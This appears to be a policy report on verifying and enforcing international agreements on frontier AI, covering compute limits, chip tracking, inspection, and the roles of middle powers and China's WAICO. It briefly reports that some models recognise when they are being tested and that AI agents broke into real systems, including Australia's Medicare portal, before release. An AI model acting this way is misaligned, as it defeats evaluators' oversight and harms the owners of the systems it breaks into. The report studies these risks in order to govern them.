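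The new chip rule could widen the gap. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast comes from people close to Moonshot, which would benefit from looser rules. If the forecast is right, the controls would give the United States a longer lead than public comparisons of models suggest, but they would also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips.

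A large lead can make cooperation easier instead of encouraging secrecy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks with China. A country that is two years ahead can share test methods, and even slow down a little, without losing its lead. If it is only five months ahead, it has less time to spare, but secrecy also protects a smaller lead. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

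## Could a binding agreement on frontier AI be verified and enforced?

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI isn't in force yet, and it would do little to limit frontier development. Campaigners and researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. Whether rivals could accept one depends partly on whether they could catch each other cheating and what they could do about it.

### The Council of Europe convention

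A country that joins the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) must make sure that its public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must protect privacy and equality, let people challenge AI decisions that seriously affect their rights, and manage risks throughout a system's life, which includes testing before first use "where appropriate". Each country must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but it makes that decision itself.

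Countries have looser duties where private companies are concerned. They must address the risks that companies create, but they can choose how. In their declarations, Norway says it will apply the convention's principles directly to companies, Ukraine says it will take other measures, and the EU says it will rely mainly on its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

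The convention exempts most of what could go wrong with frontier AI before release. Countries don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. It also leaves out research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A break-in by an AI agent during a test might meet that condition if the agent reached personal data, but training a dangerous model inside a company's laboratory probably wouldn't.

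Members would report on their progress within two years of joining and periodically after that. Their representatives would meet as a Conference of the Parties, which could interpret the convention and make recommendations but couldn't punish anyone. Countries would settle disputes by negotiation, and any of them could leave with a few months' notice.

Twenty countries and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. The Council of Europe counts all G7 members among the signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It needs four more ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention wouldn't take effect until 1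 April 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. He calls the convention "expressive hard law" because signing a binding text improves a government's reputation before the text binds it to much. Ratification takes parliamentary time and would create the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually narrow each government's freedom to write its own rules. Governments may hesitate to accept that while their competitors don't, in which case concern for competitiveness is delaying even this modest treaty.

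### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. More than 300 prominent people support it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The organisers, two non-profits called the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, don't endorse a particular list but give examples:

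- Nobody may let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.
- Nobody may deploy AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody may build AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without explicit human permission.
- Nobody may build AI that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

Governments would negotiate the final list and write it into national law. National regulators would license and audit advanced systems, and an independent international body would check compliance.

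Governments have not agreed on any such treaty, and less than four weeks of 2026 remain. The deadline was unrealistic from the start. The call asked for working rules with strong enforcement by the end of the year, but the organisers' own plan would only have got governments to invite or launch negotiations by then.

The examples also differ in how easy they are to check. Inspectors could test whether a model helps with weapons, but proving that a general staff has kept AI out of its nuclear planning would be much harder. The United States and China have already agreed on that principle without any checks.

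### A moratorium on superintelligence

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public support. The statement didn't say who would judge the consensus. A detailed draft treaty followed from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training by the number of calculations it takes:

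| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times the banned amount, and the EU presumes systemic risk only at ten times the banned amount. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one above the limits, and this halt could last for decades. Governments would also ban research that makes AI more capable or undermines inspection. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run the inspections.

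Another proposal would control chips instead of counting calculations. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of the research group behind the proposal, describes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Owners would then phase out their old chips. The researchers think the pause could hold for a decade or more.

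The Future of Life Institute has also suggested steps countries could take without a treaty. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

### An international institution

The Call for Control does not specify how its proposed institution would set standards or respond when AI crosses a capability threshold. In one possible version, developers would run agreed tests on each new model and report any result close to a threshold. The institution would check the result and call a meeting, where governments would decide whether the developer could continue.

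An agreement based on a capability threshold would depend entirely on tests, but safety institutes can get different scores from the same model, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it has been at least partly trained. A limit on the computation used in training applies before training starts, but is only a rough guide to danger. The two would work better together, with large training runs triggering tests and the results determining what happens next.

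Researchers have suggested several forms for such a body. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) recommends that governments negotiate a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It also compares three ways of coordinating governments' work: a council, a mechanism linking existing UN agencies, and an observatory. Norway paid for the study before its prime minister helped launch the Call. Governments don't negotiate rules in the UN Dialogue, and it got no new money from the UN's regular budget.

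A more ambitious plan, by the researcher Haydn Belfield, includes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2026 members of the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a non-binding resolution that also called for an international agreement along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*).

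### How verification would work

Most proposals start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and very few companies can make them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development. Checking a limit on training would take about six steps:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and the data centres that hold them.
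2. Inspectors compare the declaration with production and sales records.
3. They look for data centres that nobody declared.
4. They follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.
5. They check what the chips in those buildings are doing.
6. Evaluators test the finished models.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods by how ready they are. The table combines the main ratings with what outsiders can see:

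| What to check | From outside | With inspectors or trusted hardware | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and trade records | A registry of serial numbers; signals that confirm a chip's location | Trade records usable now; registry and location checks within reach |
| Data centres | Satellite images and heat | Site visits and electricity records | Usable now for large sites |
| Training runs | Almost nothing | Cloud company records; counters on chips; re-running parts of the training | Records usable now; the rest needs research |
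| Evaluation results | Only what the developer publishes | Outside testers; secure chips that certify a result | Testing happens now by consent; certification needs research |

In principle, a trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Setting up and running a system of such servers could cost less than $1 million over several years.

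Checking what a chip is doing is much harder. In one proposed method, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick some of those intervals, repeat the training steps and see whether they get the same result. This would catch a false description of a declared training run, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden run. Nobody has yet worked out a version that is both provably secure and efficient.

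Secure areas on some chips could one day prove that a developer ran a particular safety test, or stayed under a limit, without revealing the model. They don't yet work across the thousands of chips in a frontier training run. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but that figure comes from tests where the hardware's owner was cooperating.

Ansari cites estimates that counters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began now, inspectors couldn't rely on them before about 2032. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make the chips harder to track.

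A treaty could still start without these tools, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is switched off far more easily than they can confirm what it is computing. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, therefore expects a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them reopen for permitted work, which would make governments more willing to sign.

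#### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and asked where each part of verification would break down. They expect that inspectors could monitor known chips and track new ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Finding chips that are already hidden is the weak point. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to particular data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

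Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones look much more like ordinary buildings. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government deliberately hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that aims to prevent human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to play down what inspectors could do.

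The importance of a hidden data centre depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals name one: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden site would reach those limits in these times:

| Training banned above | Proposal | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
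| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 8 years | 10 months |

A looser limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it allows more powerful models. Scher and colleagues try to solve this by also proposing a ban on groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. But the smallest group that satellites can reliably spot is about 600 times larger than that limit, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and tracking chips from the factory.

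### Is nuclear inspection a good model?

Nuclear inspection and AI verification both start with a scarce physical ingredient. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors count it, watch it with cameras and take samples to detect undeclared work. A chip registry would track AI chips in a similar way. Ansari also borrows the IAEA's standard that tampering with equipment must leave evidence but need not be impossible.

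The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb hardly changes (the IAEA has long treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough), whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year. Plutonium also leaves physical traces, while a chip used to train a banned model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Anyone who gets a trained model's file can also copy it.

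The treaty's inspections also fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to open up the two leading powers, so American and Soviet arms control is a closer comparison. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the two governments, negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, disagreed over how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal.

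A first AI treaty could follow the same approach and cover only training runs too big to hide. It would be weaker than most campaigners want, but it would need fewer inspections and less trust.

### Is civil aviation a better one?

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common standards and audits how well countries supervise their own aviation industries. It can't ground planes, but countries enforce safety themselves by refusing entry to airlines, as the EU does with its list of banned carriers. Governments could treat AI the same way, by accepting each other's tests and keeping out models from countries that don't test properly. This would demand less of rivals than nuclear-style inspection, and it fits the work that safety institutes already do.

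The comparison with aviation works for products on sale but not for development. The AI agents of 2026 broke into real systems before they were released, whereas an aircraft is harmless until it flies. AI systems, unlike aircraft, may also be able to detect when they are being inspected. A government might expect to gain a great deal of power over its rivals by skipping safety work on AI, but no country gains such power by flying unsafe planes. Aviation-style rules would therefore work better on careless companies than on a government determined to get ahead of its rivals.

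### Enforcement

American law requires security agreements with companies over foreign investments to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to a former official in an article published by Homeland Security Newswire. An AI treaty that met the first three requirements would still need a penalty strong enough to deter violations.

Chip supply is the most promising source of such penalties. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Ansari cites an assessment that American export controls have mostly succeeded in limiting the spread of the most advanced chips, though some buyers have obtained them through other countries.

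A country that lost its supply could still use the chips it already had, so the penalty would take years to have its full effect. The penalty would also be one-sided, because most of the key suppliers are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Those countries could punish China much more easily than China could punish the United States. China's main leverage is its hold on the supply of refined rare earths, which the hardwired pause researchers list among the industry's bottlenecks. Beijing already objects to the existing export controls, so it would probably want a share in running any that enforced an agreement.

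Off-switches built into chips could act faster. A chip would stop working properly unless an authority kept renewing its licence. The technology needs years of research, and whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's AI industry.

Governments can enforce rules on AI companies by making compliance a condition of market access. The EU's experience suggests that this works well, and it does not require a world treaty. It has little effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing.

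Broader trade sanctions can put pressure on a government, but they don't always change its decisions. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later despite heavy pressure. Scher and colleagues propose starting with sanctions and visa bans, then acting to "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if those fail. That threat might be believable against a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent. The United States and China would therefore have to want the treaty enough to keep to it mostly by choice.

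### Objections and replies

Critics point out that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so a fixed limit on training compute allows increasingly capable AI as training becomes more efficient. Governments could lower the limit over time and restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that they would need to restrict the research, since algorithms and data would keep improving even under perfect chip controls. Few people can currently push the frontier forward, and they need chips to test their ideas, so inspectors could focus on those people and their chips. That advantage will shrink as AI takes over more of the research. The best reply to the critics is that an agreement only has to last until safety research catches up, though nobody knows how long that will take.

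Open-weight models raise a related problem, because no treaty can recall a file that people have already downloaded. A treaty could stop the supply of stronger models, which also come from large training runs, and the MIRI draft bans large amounts of further training on existing ones. Since released models can't be recalled, there is a good argument for acting before the next generation comes out. A treaty would do nothing about the open-weight models that can already help hackers, and governments need better defences against those.

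Companies and militaries also fear that inspectors would steal their secrets, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Rivals could reduce this risk by checking results on a computer that both sides trust, or by using chips that certify a few facts and reveal nothing else. Neither method is ready. Until one is, inspectors could count chips and confirm that machines are off, which would reveal little about how anyone's model works.

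A treaty could also concentrate power. Under the MIRI draft, two governments, one of them a dictatorship, would at first decide what everyone else may build. The draft's supporters reply that racing also concentrates power, with fewer rules. The United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks without a treaty, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reported. Negotiators could require several governments to agree before anyone switched off a chip. They could also give more countries a seat on the council, though each extra seat would slow decisions.

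Finally, a halt would delay benefits such as new medicines. Supporters of a pause answer that people would keep today's models and could use them far more widely. The hardwired pause would encourage this, because a chip built for one model is a better investment if the model won't soon be out of date. The same researchers suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where some training could continue. These could preserve some of the research a halt would stop, but they would also bring together the chips and experts needed for the most dangerous work. They would therefore need the strictest inspection.

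## What can countries without frontier AI developers do?

Most countries bear the risks of frontier AI but have no say in how developers build it. In Australia, for example, an American company's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Some of these countries have serious AI companies, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but none at the frontier. A large part of the reason is that they lack computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 American data centres held AI chips equivalent to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100s, Chinese ones held 231,000, and those in the other six G7 countries held 79,000 in total. The count covers only the large clusters that researchers at Epoch AI had identified, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

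These countries still have some leverage:

| Lever | Who holds it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU above all | Small countries may lose the models before developers give in |
| Chip supply | The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea | All three rely on the United States for their defence |
| Energy | Countries with power to spare, such as Norway, Canada and the Gulf states | Developers can build elsewhere |
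| Talent | Most rich countries, and India | Researchers can move to California |
| Testing expertise | Britain above all | Developers can refuse access |
| Votes in international bodies | Every member state | A UN majority can't compel a developer |

Chip supply is the strongest source of leverage, but the countries that have it are among the least free to use it against the US government. Most other forms of leverage, such as market access and electricity supply, work better when several countries use them together, because a developer can easily do without one small market or one country's electricity.

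### Building frontier models together

Abecassis and colleagues, 29 researchers and policy specialists, want "bridge powers" to build frontier models jointly. These are countries with good researchers, data and some computing power, but too little of each to keep up alone. They don't name the countries.

They argue that such countries must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off, degrade the service or take their data. If they avoid those models, their economies and armies fall behind. A cut-off did happen seven months later, when the US government temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models. Open-weight models are only a partial answer, because a government could stop the next release on security grounds.

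The price is rising fast. Abecassis and colleagues projected these costs from past growth:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The training figures leave out researchers' pay, and a leading developer may do several such training runs a year. The figures may also be too low, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing centres, and by 2028 a single leading cluster could cost nearly that much. A group of rich countries could afford such a cluster, but only by giving the joint project computing power they had planned to use at home.

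The project would need chips as well as money, and most of the chips would come from American companies. So the US government could block the project, even though it is meant to reduce dependence on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this in a note and say that fixing it would take separate investment in chipmaking.

They are more optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that includes researchers who left for American companies years ago and people from countries that might never join the partnership. The partnership could try to recruit all 87, but the figure is little help in estimating how many would come.

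The partnership would have a few central laboratories. As at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff according to their means, and could get access in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would make most decisions, because waiting for every government to agree would be too slow.

#### Would it add another racer?

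Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of countries, which they want to reach the AI frontier and then "track or even surpass" it. They make responsible development a strategic goal and propose working on trustworthy AI, but they set no capability threshold at which the partnership would stop. They also expect it to strengthen its members' armed forces.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third equally capable team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when no team knows its own or the others' capability and losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The partnership would start well behind, so these figures overstate the danger it would add. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that stayed behind the leaders would add no danger directly. But Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which the developer that is behind races even while the leader pauses.

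A third frontier developer would also complicate any American-Chinese agreement to slow down, because the agreement would then need its consent. This is one of the members' aims, since it would get them into the negotiations.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership wouldn't need to chase profit or market share, and that its reputation for responsibility could push private developers to behave better in order to compete for researchers. This is possible, but CERN never had to worry that a rival could win a war by making a discovery first. A founding treaty that required outside testing and kept the partnership behind the frontier until safety research caught up would be more reassuring than good intentions alone, though members would lose some of the independence they are paying for.

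A much smaller version is already under way. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) says the two countries launched the alliance in February 2026 to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. It names LawZero, the non-profit of Blueprint co-author Yoshua Bengio, as a possible partner. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that in September the two governments announced up to CA$300 million for LawZero's "Scientist AI", which LawZero means to be trustworthy from the outset. The money wouldn't pay for one leading training run at 2025 prices, so LawZero is unlikely to join the race soon. If its approach works, the two governments will have something that larger developers might want to copy.

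### Acting as a bloc on standards

Countries can influence frontier models without building any if enough of them demand the same tests. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release. It is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and recommends rules that national regulators then apply.

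The idea goes back to the G7 summit in June 2026. According to The Logic, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum where countries could set AI standards together, and Carney compared it to the financial board. Amodei and Demis Hassabis wanted the United States to lead. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reported that Carney agreed it could. Three months later at the UN, Trump rejected global control of AI, which left the plan without its expected leader.

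Canada has convened ministers from other countries on AI safety but hasn't quite taken the lead. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, met with G20 ministers on 18 September and spoke to his G7 counterparts four days later, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Nobody appears to have published a list of who attended the first meeting or what they agreed. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to its domestic legislation and its funding for Bengio (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He also wants a "red phone" for AI emergencies, according to Global News' *G7, G20 working on 'pragmatic' approach to AI regulation, minister says*. The AI safety organization he wants to set up with the G7 did not exist by late September.

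The United States belongs to both the G7 and the G20, and China belongs to the G20, so neither group is a coalition of countries without frontier developers. A smaller group could act without the United States and China, as Canada, Norway and others did when they signed the Call for Control, but it would have to withstand American pressure. Canada had pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August. In early September, after American officials had urged the G20 not to regulate AI, Solomon still said Canada would keep its own rules, according to *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules* (Hemmadi, 2026).

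France and Germany announced a partnership on AI safety and development on 17 July 2026. They wanted a shared voice in the global AI market and said some projects were already in preparation, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). Since then, they have not always backed the same initiatives. Germany signed the Call for Control in September but France did not, and Germany was not among the first signatories of the Paris call that France launched in November. This doesn't necessarily mean they disagree about safety, but it is a poor start for a bloc.

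The Paris call may be the most useful basis for joint action. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and left the text open to others. The version that Government.nl published a day later adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine, and includes verification among the subjects that need quick results. Its signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, both during development and after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, so if several governments adopted the same standard, they could hold these companies to that promise.

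No such standard exists yet. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the call contains no shared risk limits and that the French Center for AI Safety complained it was too weak. Google and Meta could ignore it.

A common standard would have some force if developers had to meet it to sell in the countries that adopted it. The EU, Japan, Britain and Canada have nearly 700 million people between them, and leaving all four markets would cost a developer far more than leaving Britain's alone. But the four disagree about how much to require by law. They could start by accepting each other's test results, which Britain and Canada are already working towards.

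Some of the developers' own staff might welcome this. BetaKit reported that a policy advocate told a Canadian event in June that people at several American companies wanted "middle powers to step up to the plate". This is weak evidence, because the speaker was anonymous and was passing on private conversations.

### Why many lower-income countries want access first

Before the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building above safety. Capacity-building means helping countries get the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and a health ministry without reliable internet is already missing out on the benefits of AI, whereas a loss of control over a future model may never happen. A poor country also has little influence over developers in California or Hangzhou, but it has a better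 chance of obtaining training places or cheap computing time.

Building AI capacity can also improve safety, depending on what the money funds. According to the UN scientific panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to shape the technology as well as unequal access to it. A government needs engineers and computers to test whether a model's safeguards work in its own languages. In the safety institutes' joint exercises, safeguards often worked badly in Swahili. The same engineers could help fix weaknesses in hospital networks before an AI agent finds them. Funding chatbots in schools would do much less for safety.

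Some of these countries also resent being left out. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South (mostly poorer countries outside Europe and North America) to shape AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the complaint on their behalf in Shanghai ten days later. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

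### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Guterres was speaking at the launch of a body that offers these countries a seat. Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37:

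| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Iran |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |

By November there were 38. That month China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian business site Klerk reported that Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November. In November WAICO was still preparing to begin full operations, and it isn't clear that the agreement is in force for the other members.

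A council of members will make the decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The three priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. The agreement also mentions reducing risks, but none of the priorities involves testing frontier models. At the same conference, China offered developing countries 5,000 training places, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

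Critics in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, but ten of the 29 original signatories were African, so they may have meant that few African leaders came in person. Their point about commitments is stronger, because Chinese companies' open-weight models have so far helped poorer countries more than Chinese diplomats' promises have.

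Joining requires little of a government and may bring training and technology. The risk is that members come to depend on China as a supplier, the kind of dependency that Abecassis and colleagues describe. SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese standards simply because few have the expertise to propose others. Open-weight models limit the dependency, but only while China keeps releasing good ones, and Beijing is moving towards keeping its most sensitive models within China.

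Several WAICO members are avoiding tying themselves to one group. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. South Africa also backed the Call for Control, and Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes. Joining several groups gives a small country more than one supplier and source of advice, provided it has enough officials to take part in all of them.

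### Who attends, and who can test?

Africa's share of the seats gives a rough measure of who takes part:

| Forum | Countries | African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 | 3 |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 10 | 0 |
| Network of safety institutes | 9, plus the EU | 1 |
| Paris call (November 2026) | 9 | 1 |
| WAICO (July 2026) | 37 | 13 |
| UN Global Dialogue (July 2026) | 193 | 54 |

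Fewer African governments take part in bodies whose members discuss frontier risks in detail or test models than in bodies that do neither. Some participants found the UN Dialogue abstract, and its mandate covers only one more session.

Testing capacity is even more concentrated than attendance. Nobody appears to have published a country-by-country count, but even Kenya, the only African member of the institutes' network, relied on Singapore to run the tests it wrote. In Geneva in July, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and expertise. The Paris signatories also want the institutes' network to make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. Shared results would help governments that can't run their own tests, but those governments would still have to trust whoever ran the tests. Computing time,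 access to the models and a few trained staff would make Kenya more independent than shared results would, and would cost far less than a frontier model.
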